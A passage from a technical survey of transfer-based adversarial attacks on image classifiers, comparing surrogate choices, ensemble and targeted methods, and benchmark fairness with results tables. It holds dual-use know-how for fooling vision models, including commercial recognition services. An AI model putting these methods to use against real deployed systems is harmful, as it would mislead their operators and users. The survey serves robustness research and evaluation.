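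The best L2 limit for convolutional targets is about 0.1. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each by less than a tenth of a brightness level. The best limit for transformers is higher, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's design has to compromise between the two. Success on ordinary networks falls steeply when the limit is far above the best one. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use, so attacks on it leave those patterns intact.

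*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with two quantities, gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target model at the same image. Smoothness depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over images. This eigenvalue measures how quickly the gradient can change as the pixels change. It is low for a smooth surrogate, so a gradient computed at one image stays accurate over larger changes to the pixels.

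As the perturbation limit used in adversarial training grows, the surrogate becomes smoother, but its gradients become less similar to those of ordinary networks. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at small limits but not at large ones. Zhang and Hu's group also adapted a lower bound on transfer that includes both smoothness and similarity. Their experiments are better evidence than this bound, which depends on the lowest similarity over all images and so probably guarantees very little for ordinary networks, whose gradients are often nearly at right angles to each other.

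The group hypothesized that adversarial training reduces gradient similarity because the surrogate learns from images unlike the ones the target model learned from. To test this, they trained surrogates with four common techniques that also alter the training data: blending images, pasting a patch of one image into another, blanking out patches, and softening the labels. All four reduced gradient similarity and made transfer worse. By contrast, transforming images during the attack itself usually helps transfer.

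Some training methods make surrogates smoother without altering the data. Penalising the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels gave the smoothest surrogates. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, gave the highest gradient similarity. Perturbations from surrogates trained with both methods transferred better than those from existing approaches, and also fooled three commercial image-recognition services.

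### Do robust surrogates fool robust models?

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (December 2025) compared robust and standard surrogates on a larger scale. They adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet and took standard-trained weights from a public collection. The transfer test used four small surrogate designs (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger target designs, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 images with ε = 16/255, using a momentum attack that averages gradients over darkened copies of the image. The table shows the target models' average accuracy, so lower means better transfer.

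| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Targets with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard training | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Awad and colleagues call the result a paradox, since a defence that protects one model also makes it a better surrogate for attacking others. But switching to robust surrogates lowers the accuracy of ordinary targets by only six percentage points, compared with 35 for robust targets. Most of the robust networks also label only 57% to 69% of clean images correctly, so the attack does not cause all of their errors.

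Awad and colleagues' robust networks were only mildly robust, having been trained against perturbations of at most two brightness levels, an eighth of the limit in the attack. Their results therefore fit the earlier finding about slightly robust surrogates, but don't show that networks with much stronger adversarial training would work as well. Against adversarially trained targets, however, Springer and colleagues found that success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness. A surrogate too robust to work well against ordinary models may therefore be a good choice against a defended one.

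### Fine-tuning towards the data

The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA), from *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), has the best average among attacks that modify a single surrogate. Its premise is that an image fools many classifiers if the perturbation makes it untypical of its class. Classifiers trained on similar photographs have few such images in their training data, so they are likely to be unreliable on them.

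To find the right direction, the attacker would need the gradient of log p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the probability density of images x within class y. Moving an image against this gradient makes it less typical of the class. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that it still classifies correctly and its own gradient matches this gradient as closely as possible. An ordinary attack on the surrogate then pushes the image away from its class. Because the density is a property of the images rather than of any one network, its gradient is a plausible common direction for many models. The true density is unknown, so fine-tuning can only approximate its gradient.

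The next table uses the 2026 protocol of Wang and colleagues to compare methods that modify a ResNet-50 surrogate. The averages cover the same groups as in the earlier benchmark tables. The table also includes OPS, which leaves the surrogate unchanged, for comparison.

| Attack | Other convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
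| SGM | 64.9% | 33.9% | 46.5% |
| LinBP | 72.1% | 30.7% | 46.6% |
| BPA | 92.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Model Alignment | 90.6% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | 89.5% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 91.2% |

Model Alignment fine-tunes the surrogate so that its predictions agree more closely with those of one independently trained network. Adversarial Weight Tuning uses adversarial examples to adjust the surrogate's weights, making its loss smoother and its maxima flatter. Both do much better than MI-FGSM. This fits the account of Zhang and Hu's group, since the first method is designed to increase agreement between models and the second to increase smoothness.

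DRA comes close to OPS and may need far less computation per image. If the benchmark ran it with ten steps of MI-FGSM, the usual setting for such methods, DRA needed ten gradients per image, compared with 260 for OPS at its default setting. DRA also requires fine-tuning the surrogate once. Matching the data's gradient doesn't by itself explain DRA's success, because the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack has a similar aim and averages only 48.1%. That attack replaces the ReLU with a smooth function and rescales the residual modules instead of changing the weights.

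In the benchmark, the Dark Surrogate Model is a partial exception to the finding that augmented training data make surrogates worse. It trains a new surrogate on images with pasted patches and averages 58.3%. The surrogate learns from another network's full list of class probabilities instead of simple labels, and the benefit may outweigh the harm done by the altered images.

### Attacking several networks at once

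If an image fools several different networks, it is more likely to fool one more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, turned this idea into an ensemble attack. Given k surrogates and a chosen wrong label t, it solves

minimise −log( α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + … + αₖpₖ(t) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

where pᵢ(t) is the probability that surrogate i gives label t, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d is the distance between the original and altered images. An untargeted version lowers the averaged probability of the correct label instead. In their experiments the group gave all surrogates equal weight and set λ to zero, so the size of the perturbation depended on the optimiser's settings.

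The experiment used three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly. Each network served in turn as the target, with the other four as surrogates for the attack. The table compares the target's accuracy under this attack with its accuracy under an attack on the best single surrogate.

| Target model | Best single surrogate | Other four networks together |
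|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 13% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 19% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% | 5% |

The ensemble did no better than VGG-16 alone on GoogLeNet, though its perturbations were smaller. The root-mean-square change was about 17 brightness levels for the ensemble and 23 for single surrogates. Both exceed 16, the maximum for an attack within ε = 16/255, so these near-perfect rates come from unusually large perturbations.

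The group also submitted targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose networks and training data they did not know. They judged its labels irrelevant for 57% of the images made with VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made with an ensemble.

Averaging probabilities can let one surrogate hide the failure of another. If two surrogates give label t probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the average is 0.455 and the loss is only 0.79, even though the second network is far from fooled. Averaging the two networks' separate losses gives 2.36. Dong's group later proposed averaging either the losses or the logits.

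The benchmark's ensembles use ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, the four convolutional networks it also tests on, so transformers are the fairer test of transfer.

| Attack | Surrogates | ViT | Average of four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 14.5% | 22.8% |
| Plain ensemble | Four networks | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| SVRE | Four networks | 31.5% | 54.2% |
| AdaEA | Four networks | 32.1% | 54.1% |
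| SMER | Four networks | 33.0% | 55.3% |
| CWA | Four networks | 23.9% | 39.7% |
| LGV | Variants of one network | 28.0% | 44.6% |
| MBA | Variants of one network | 53.7% | 71.0% |

The average more than doubles with four surrogates instead of one. But the three added networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the number of surrogates and how much from their variety.

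SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and CWA combine the surrogates' gradients in more elaborate ways, for example by giving some networks more weight or reducing conflicts between their gradients. Wang and colleagues report that, on the transformers, SMER gains one percentage point over a plain ensemble, SVRE and AdaEA gain nothing, and CWA loses almost 15 points. These figures hardly support their conclusion that such methods outperform a plain ensemble.

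LGV and MBA make many surrogates from one. LGV continues to train a finished network at a high learning rate, which makes the weights move around. It saves copies along the way and attacks them in random order. MBA fine-tunes the network once to estimate a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the weights that are plausible given the training data. It then samples networks from this distribution and raises their average loss. (The benchmark's caption lists four surrogates for every attack in this group. The rates for LGV on the convolutional networks suggest that it used only ResNet-50, and MBA, which also works from one network, probably did too.)

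MBA's result suggests that perturbations made with many plausible versions of one network can transfer better than those made with a few networks of different designs. The quality of the surrogate also matters. With a single fine-tuned surrogate, DRA fools the four transformers on 82.0% of images, well above every ensemble in the table. Adding variants to a good surrogate doesn't always help, since Zhang and Hu's group found that LGV can make their best surrogates worse.

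### Convolutional and transformer surrogates

Evidence is mixed on whether perturbations transfer better when the surrogate shares the target's design. In tests by Liu and Chen's group, perturbations from VGG-16 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 17%, compared with 18% and 21% for those from the two other ResNets. These perturbations were so large that nearly everything transferred, which may have hidden a benefit of similar design. Awad and colleagues found unusually strong transfer within some families even with standard training, for example from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base.

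A vision transformer has other components that an attacker can use. Its tokens are lists of numbers that represent the patches, and its attention layers mix the tokens with weights that depend on the image. PNA-PatchOut ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention branch and leaves random patches out of the perturbation. Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) scales the gradient inside the network and removes its most extreme entries, so a few tokens can't dominate the direction of a step. Adaptive Token Tuning also scales the gradient, layer by layer, and drops some patches. LL2S varies the network itself, for instance by thinning out its attention and shuffling the attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer.

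The table shows how these attacks perform in the benchmark with ViT as the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Four convolutional networks | Three other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNA-PatchOut | 47.3% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| TGR | 57.9% | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| Adaptive Token Tuning | 61.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| LL2S | 76.8% | 84.3% | 85.8% |

Perturbations from ViT fool convolutional networks almost as often as they fool other transformers. Perturbations from ResNet-50 fool convolutional networks much more often than transformers. BPA, for example, succeeds on 92.1% of images against the other convolutional networks and 58.0% against transformers. The choice of targets may partly explain this pattern, since VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 are easy to fool from almost any surrogate. The benchmark has no result for plain MI-FGSM on ViT, so it doesn't show how much the special treatment of tokens and attention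 improves transfer.

Adversarial training of the surrogate can evidently improve transfer between different architectures. In Springer's test, mild adversarial training of a ResNet-50 surrogate raised the success rate of targeted attacks on ViT from 3.9% to 33.4%. Awad and colleagues also found that adversarially trained surrogates improved transfer in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers.

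### When surrogate and target share a backbone

As in the attack on the captioner, an attacker who knows which public backbone the developers started from can use it as the surrogate. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied this case with 352 classifiers built from 21 backbones. They adapted the backbones to four image datasets, either by retraining all the weights or by training only one or three new layers on top. They then compared about 20,000 surrogate-target pairs that shared a backbone but could differ in how it was adapted.

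Not knowing whether the developer retrained all the weights weakens an attack the most. Not knowing the training images matters less, and not knowing the number of added layers matters least. If the developer trained only the added layers, the surrogate and target have identical weights everywhere else, and transfer attacks do almost as well as white-box ones. If the developer retrained all the weights, attacks computed on other adapted models are much weaker.

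The group also tried a backbone attack that uses no adapted surrogate at all. It takes PGD steps that raise

1 − cos( B(x′), B(x) )

where B(x) is the backbone's output for image x. Like NRDM, the attack starts from a slightly noisy copy and needs no label. It did better than nearly all the attacks that used adapted surrogates. In a separate test with one ResNet-50 backbone, an attacker who had only the backbone's weights did at least as well on average as one who knew every detail of the target's training but had no weights.

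Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beats Square Attack, a strong black-box attack. This result is weaker than it sounds because they allowed Square Attack only ten trial images per photograph, whereas AutoAttack allows it up to 5,000. The comparison with white-box attacks is more informative, and the backbone attack was nearly as effective as those.

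## Can a transferred perturbation force a chosen label?

Most of the success rates so far count any wrong label as a success. Early targeted perturbations almost never produced their chosen label on a second network. In the five-network experiment by Liu and colleagues, every targeted perturbation worked on its own surrogate, but other networks gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time. Untargeted perturbations of the same size fooled those networks on 61% to 95% of the images. Larger targeted perturbations did no better. Only the group's ensemble attack made an unseen network give the chosen label for a sizeable share of images.

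An untargeted attack in effect targets whichever label is easiest to reach, and that label can differ between models. If the surrogate labels a perturbed beagle a foxhound and the target model labels it a basset, the attack has succeeded on both. A targeted attack needs both models to assign the image the same distant class. Few classes lie close to any one image. Liu's group mapped the labels that five networks assigned on a plane through one photograph, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. Each network assigned between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane.

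Targeted success is stronger evidence than untargeted success about what models have in common. A model can mislabel an image because the perturbation hid the original object, or because it would have mislabelled the clean image anyway. Neither is likely to produce a label chosen in advance, which a random guess among 1,000 classes would match 0.1% of the time. If the chosen label transfers, the target model must have associated the perturbation with the same class as the surrogate did.

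### Why cross-entropy stalls

A targeted attack usually lowers the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class t, −log pₜ. The derivative of this loss with respect to the class's logit zₜ is

pₜ − 1

so it approaches zero as the surrogate becomes certain of the chosen label. The derivatives for the other classes are their probabilities, which add up to 1 − pₜ and shrink at the same rate. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, proposed minimising −zₜ instead, which has a derivative of −1 however certain the surrogate is.

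Suppose the chosen class leads each of the other 999 classes by the same margin:

| Lead in logits | Probability of chosen class | Derivative, cross-entropy | Derivative, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | −0.87 | −1 |
| 10 | 95.7% | −0.043 | −1 |
| 15 | 99.97% | −0.0003 | −1 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | −0.000002 | −1 |

A lead of 10 for the chosen class is enough to fool the surrogate, but the lead may be much smaller on another network, so a larger lead on the surrogate helps the attack transfer.

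The vanishing derivative can't be the whole explanation, because these attacks step by the sign of the gradient and ignore its size. Size does matter when the attacker accumulates momentum without normalising each gradient, as *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does. In the example, a gradient from a lead of 5 would then count about 2,850 times as much as one from a lead of 15, and the later steps would mostly repeat the earlier direction. Zhao's formula normalises each gradient, which should cancel most of this effect. The two losses' gradients also point in different directions, because cross-entropy raises the chosen logit relative to its rivals, while the logit attack raises it regardless of them.

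Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had stopped their attacks too soon, typically after 20 steps or fewer. The table gives targeted success rates with ε = 16/255. Both attacks used momentum, a blurred gradient, and random resizing and padding. Of these, the resizing and padding helped most.

| Surrogate → target model | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
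|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception-v3 → VGG-16 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 3.7% |

The two losses give similar results in most rows after 20 steps, and the difference appears only with more steps. The choice of surrogate model matters at least as much as the choice of loss. Even after 300 steps, perturbations computed on VGG-16 and Inception-v3 rarely made another model predict the chosen label.

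The success rate also depends on which label is chosen. When Zhao and colleagues chose the class that ranked second on the clean image, the cross-entropy attack succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit attack on 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked class, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. They also sent 100 images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels per image. The chosen class appeared in the list for 18% of the logit attack's images and 7% of the cross-entropy attack's, although both attacks removed the correct label for 51% of images.

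*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that over many steps the logit attack also raises the logits of other classes considerably, and aims instead for a wide margin between the target logit and the others. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing targeted transferability via suppressing high-confidence labels*, found that labels given high confidence by the surrogate tend to keep it on the target model, so their method also suppresses those labels. Both refinements bring only small gains. In later tests by Zeng's group with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the logit attack had an average success rate of 38.6% on four other networks, compared with 39.9% for the margin version and 40.9% for the suppression method.

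### Mixing in clean features

A targeted attack can make the surrogate certain by exaggerating a handful of features that the target model hardly uses. Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), from Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, interferes with the surrogate's features during the attack so that a few are not enough. It works as follows:

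1. Run a batch of clean images through the surrogate and store the feature maps of its deeper layers.
2. At each attack step, select each of these layers with a probability of 10%.
3. In the selected layers, replace the attacked image's features f with

(1 − α) · f + α · f_clean

where f_clean comes from a randomly chosen image in the batch and α is drawn separately for each channel, between 0 and 0.75.

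4. Compute the logit loss from the mixed features and update the pixels as usual.

If f_clean comes from the attacked image, mixing shrinks the perturbation's shift to as little as a quarter of its size and pulls the prediction back towards the correct class. ILPD weakens the shift in much the same way. If f_clean comes from a different image, it adds evidence for another class, which the perturbation has to outweigh.

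With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding CFM's mixing to the attack raised its success rate from 30.7% to 65.5% on Inception-v3 and from 65.4% to 84.7% on VGG-16. On ViT, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 4.3%. Mixing needs no additional backward passes, so the time per image increased only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.7 seconds.

CFM works almost as well when the mixed-in features aren't clean. In a separate test on ten harder target models, its average success rate was 61.9%, and 59.2% when Byun and colleagues mixed in features from other images under attack. Using only the image's own clean features gave 55.7%. Admix, which blends the pictures instead of their features, reached 37.0%, so the gain comes mostly from disturbing features inside the network. A successor, *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024), adds feature disturbances optimised against the current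 attack.

### Fine-tuning a finished attack

Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) takes a targeted adversarial example that already exists and improves it in a few extra steps, much as ILA does for untargeted ones. Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024), in *Enhancing targeted transferability via feature space fine-tuning*, run an ordinary attack for 160 steps and then take ten steps that raise a weighted sum of the activations in one middle layer. The weights are

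w = w_chosen − 0.2 · w_original

Both terms are gradients averaged over masked copies of an image, as in FIA. The first is the gradient of the chosen class's logit on the attacked image, and the second is the gradient of the original class's logit on the clean image. Fine-tuning therefore strengthens features that support the chosen class and weakens those that support the original one.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target model, FFT raised the success rate of a cross-entropy attack from 30.5% to 49.3%, but raised the logit attack's rate only from 61.9% to 64.1%. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) observed in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* that the fine-tuned image tends to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss. They averaged the images produced during fine-tuning to move the result towards the centre. Their method raised the logit attack's rate to 69.3%, but it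 also masks patches instead of single pixels and smooths the weights, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

### Repeating the chosen class across the image

Heatmaps suggest that a chosen label can also fail to transfer because models rely on different parts of an image. In one example from Zeng's group, a perturbation made on VGG-16 added evidence for "marmoset" to one part of a picture, but ResNet-50 relied on another part to detect that class. The Everywhere Attack tries to add evidence for the chosen class all over the image. At each step, it cuts the image into a 4 × 4 grid, picks nine of the 16 blocks at random and places each on its own plain background. It then attacks these nine pictures and the whole image together, using the same chosen label for all of them.

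This raised the logit attack's average success rate across four target models from 38.6% to 49.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 2.1% to 8.4% with Inception-v3. It also raised CFM's success rate on Google Cloud Vision from 26% to 47%. But each step processes ten pictures instead of one, and Zeng and colleagues ran the original attacks for the same number of steps, so the original attacks used less computation.

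Their direct evidence for the explanation is weaker than these results. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its attention area covered 65% of ResNet-50's, up from 38%. This coverage would also increase if the surrogate's heatmap simply spread over more of the picture.

A targeted perturbation seems to contain its own picture of the class and doesn't depend much on the photograph it is added to. Zeng's group started from a plain grey image and optimised a perturbation for "chickadee" on a mildly adversarially trained ResNet-50. The logit attack produced one large bird, and the Everywhere version produced at least four small ones. Zhao's group had earlier added such a perturbation, made on VGG-16, to 1,000 unrelated photographs, and VGG-16 gave the chosen label to 65.9% of them on average. However, this was a white-box test, and the same method worked on only 4.7% of images with Inception-v3.

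### Training a generator for the chosen class

A generator can learn such patterns from many images of the chosen class. The cross-domain generator was designed for untargeted attacks. It learns from one kind of picture, such as paintings or cartoons, and produces perturbations for another, such as photographs. Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP) adapts this approach to chosen labels. It trains the generator to make a classifier's outputs for perturbed images match its outputs for real images of the chosen class, both overall and in how similar the images are to one another. Each generator is trained for one surrogate and one class, so covering ImageNet takes 1,000 generators per surrogate.

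With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target model, Zhao's group measured success rates of 79.6% for TTP and 75.9% for the logit attack at ε = 16/255. At ε = 8/255 the logit attack did better, with 44.5% against 37.5% for TTP. They suggest that TTP depends on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which is harder when each pixel can change less. Training TTP is also worthwhile only if the attacker wants many images to receive the same label.

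Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy (M3D) trains a generator of perturbations against two classifiers. The generator is trained to make both classifiers output the chosen label and to keep their outputs close together, which discourages patterns that affect only one of them.

### Targeted attacks on the 2026 benchmark

The next table compares targeted attacks under the protocol of Wang and colleagues, using the same groups of models as the earlier benchmark tables.

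| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Other convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Adversarially trained model | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | 57.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| FFT | 97.3% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.7% | 42.4% | 0.2% | 37.7% |
| Everywhere Attack | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 0.2% | 41.3% |
| TTP | 71.1% | 52.3% | 24.7% | 0.2% | 29.9% |
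| M3D | 88.5% | 76.0% | 51.3% | 0.2% | 46.8% |
| Block shuffling | 100.0% | 22.7% | 30.1% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Learned transformations | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 45.2% | 37.7% |

The method that searches for helpful image transformations at each step achieves the best targeted result, although it wasn't designed specifically for targeted attacks. Among the other methods, success in untargeted attacks is a poor predictor of success in targeted ones. Block shuffling averages 74.0% untargeted and 23.6% targeted, and BFA drops from 71.1% to 4.3%. A plain ensemble fools the four transformers on 54.4% of images but produces the chosen label on only 0.6%.

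The figure for the logit attack looks too low. It gets the chosen label on only 57.2% of images on the surrogate itself, where an attack with full access and 300 steps should rarely fail. On VGG-16 it succeeds on 22.8%, compared with 62.7% in Zhao's tests. FFT's lower score may also mean little. Zeng and colleagues warn that FFT's result depends mainly on the attack it starts from, and that comparing it with the logit attack makes no sense. In their tests, cross-entropy with FFT still did worse than the logit attack alone.

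Against the adversarially trained model, every attack except OPS produces the chosen label on 0.3% of images or less, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. But CFM produces it on 75.5% of images for a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained only against very small perturbations, with an L2 limit of 0.1.

OPS's 45.2% is hard to believe as a targeted result, because it would mean that OPS forces a chosen label on the adversarially trained model more than twice as often as on the undefended VGG-16 (19.7%). OPS also scores between 36.3% and 70.0% on the other four defences, three of which hold nearly every other targeted attack below 5%. A likely explanation is that these five figures count any wrong label as a success, as the benchmark's only success formula does. Even iterative FGSM scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained model by that count. On the eight models with standard training,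 where the figures look plausible, OPS averages 31.3%, compared with 80.4% for learned transformations. A rerun that records the labels the defended models give would show how often OPS forces the chosen one.

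## Do the reported gains hold under fair tests and against defences?

Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after variance tuning average less than its 52.7%, and three of them fall below even MI-FGSM. Seven of the 15 transformation attacks listed after the averaged form of random resizing, including Admix, average less than its 68.1%. Researchers usually report that their new attack beats its rivals, so many of them probably left out the strongest rivals or tested them under worse conditions. Wang and colleagues also note that some researchers compared new transformation attacks with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker.

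But the benchmark's own ranking is not entirely fair either. GNP, one of the ten attacks ranked below variance tuning, compares gradients at two points per step, so it probably needs only about 20 gradients per image, a tenth as many as variance tuning. Its average of 43.6% may be good for that amount of computation.

### Equal steps, unequal work

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and objected to the usual practice of comparing transfer attacks after the same number of steps. An attacker has no reason to stop at step 10 or 40, and each step may take many times as long in one attack as in another.

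One study reran a group of targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 for 30 minutes per batch of images. MI-FGSM with random resizing had been slightly weaker than SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but it was stronger when given equal time because it runs nearly twice as fast. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough, which still took less time than 40 steps of Admix. Running time depends on the hardware and the code, so the number of gradients computed would be a more portable measure, but either is better than the number of steps.

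*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, a benchmark that tests attack methods in combination and limits every method to one altered copy of the image per step, where scaling and Admix normally use several. The best combination used momentum, added noise, random resizing, small shifts and randomly dropped patches of the perturbation, and it reduced the target models' average accuracy to 42.42%. Adding scaling or Admix weakened the attack, raising that accuracy to 43.12% and 44.11% respectively. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to these two transformations may therefore come from the extra gradients, or overlap with what transformations that need less computation already provide.

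This combination is also a strong baseline for testing other kinds of attack. Many researchers had shown that a new loss or a new backward pass improves iterative FGSM, which transfers badly. Li and colleagues point out that such a test can't show whether the same change would also improve a good optimiser. With the other parts of the combination fixed, the choice among three versions of momentum hardly affected the resulting accuracy, which stayed between 42.42% and 42.46%.

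A simple baseline can overturn a published claim. The ODS-RGF attack uses surrogates to guide its trial images, but its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates by trying a transfer attack first, then running Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack failed. This cut the average number of trial images from 2,317 to 117, while ODS-RGF needed 1,242.

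### Laboratory images and real ones

Most researchers keep the attacked image in memory as fractional numbers and pass it directly to the target model, but a real attacker has to send a file. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every image as a PNG or JPEG before testing it. Saving as PNG rounds each value to a whole brightness level, which shifts it by at most half a level. JPEG is a harder test because compression also discards fine detail, where much of a perturbation may lie.

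Deployed models usually resize and crop an image before classifying it. Li and colleagues found that many researchers had left this step out. Restoring it raised the target models' average accuracy under iterative FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%. The effect is small here, but iterative FGSM had done little damage to begin with.

Test results also depend on the model weights. Torchvision, a widely used library of trained vision models, now distributes ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation. These networks are harder to fool, so attacks look more effective when tested on the old weights. Wang's group recommends using the new ones.

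Researchers also tend to choose easy conditions. Suya and colleagues found that nearly all the untargeted attacks they ran approached 100% success against ordinary models at ε = 16/255, which makes the attacks hard to compare. At 8/255, some stayed below 60%. Against an adversarially trained model, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points, and the ranking changed between hard settings.

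Perturbations within the same ε can differ in how visible they are. According to Suya and colleagues, a 2022 evaluation by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared the visibility of different attacks' perturbations under the same limit, and also tested several defences. The 2026 benchmark scores only success. This disadvantages DiffAttack, which averages 48.2%, because it gives up some transfer to make its changes harder to see.

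The three studies with the most detailed results on transfer differ in ways that affect their conclusions:

| Study | Attacks | Models | ε | Main finding about evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) | Over 30 | Ten main models, each as surrogate and as target | 8/255 | Combinations of simple methods make a much harder baseline |
| Suya and colleagues | 20 versions of iterative FGSM | Ordinary and adversarially trained targets | 8/255 and 16/255 | Rankings change when attacks get equal time |
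| Wang and colleagues | Over 100 | Mostly one surrogate; eight ordinary targets and five defences | 16/255 | Many later attacks do worse than earlier ones |

TA-Bench is the best guide to choosing a surrogate because it varies the surrogate systematically. It found that vision transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks for methods that change the loss or the backward pass. Rankings based on ResNet-50 alone, as in most of the 2026 benchmark, may not hold for an attacker who uses a transformer as the surrogate.

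### Errors that no attack caused

The 2026 benchmark's success rates include images that the target model would have mislabelled without an attack. This inflates the rates most for adversarially trained networks, which often mislabel clean images, and makes little difference for networks that rarely do.

The adversarially trained model in the benchmark comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020). They found that training on FGSM examples can match the far slower training on PGD examples if each FGSM step starts at a random point. Mądry's group had earlier found FGSM training ineffective at large ε. Many attacks whose scores differ widely on ordinary networks score close to 40% on this model, and the lowest untargeted score is 38.4%, for a generator.

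Wang and colleagues don't report the model's error on clean images, so its size has to be inferred. The weakest attacks suggest about 39%. If the clean error is e and the reported success rate is s, and images that the model already got wrong stay wrong, then the attack has destroyed this share of the model's correct answers:

(s − e) / (1 − e)

With e = 0.39, MI-FGSM falls from 40.6% to less than 3%, MEF from 47.6% to about 14%, OPS from 60.9% to 36%, and the Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) from 70.8% to 52%. OPS and DRA do considerable damage to this model, but most of the other attacks barely affect it.

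The same problem arises with randomised smoothing, where the weakest attacks score about 26%. It also inflates the benchmark's overall averages. An attack that changed nothing would score roughly 39% on the adversarially trained model, 26% on randomised smoothing and up to 8% on DiffPure, which together add nearly six percentage points to an average over 13 columns.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on a large set of models and reported the error rate without any attack beside every result. Their 17 defended ImageNet models mislabelled 28.34% of clean images on average. The OPS attack, presumably that of Guo and colleagues, raised this to 32.01% when computed on ordinary surrogates at ε = 4/255. That would be a 32% success rate by the benchmark's definition, although the attack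 added less than four percentage points to the error rate.

TA-Bench avoids the problem by using only the 5,000 images that all its target models label correctly. Another solution is to count the images whose labels the attack changes. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack turns three of those answers into errors. Counting all wrong answers after the attack gives 43%. Counting errors only among the images that the model originally labelled correctly gives 3 out of 60, or 5%. Counting changed labels gives at least 3%, and more if some of the 40 wrong answers switch to other labels.

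### Adversarial training

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested black-box attacks on some of the strongest models on the RobustBench leaderboard, using the changed-label measure. They ran the tests on 5,000 images and kept RobustBench's ImageNet limit of ε = 4/255.

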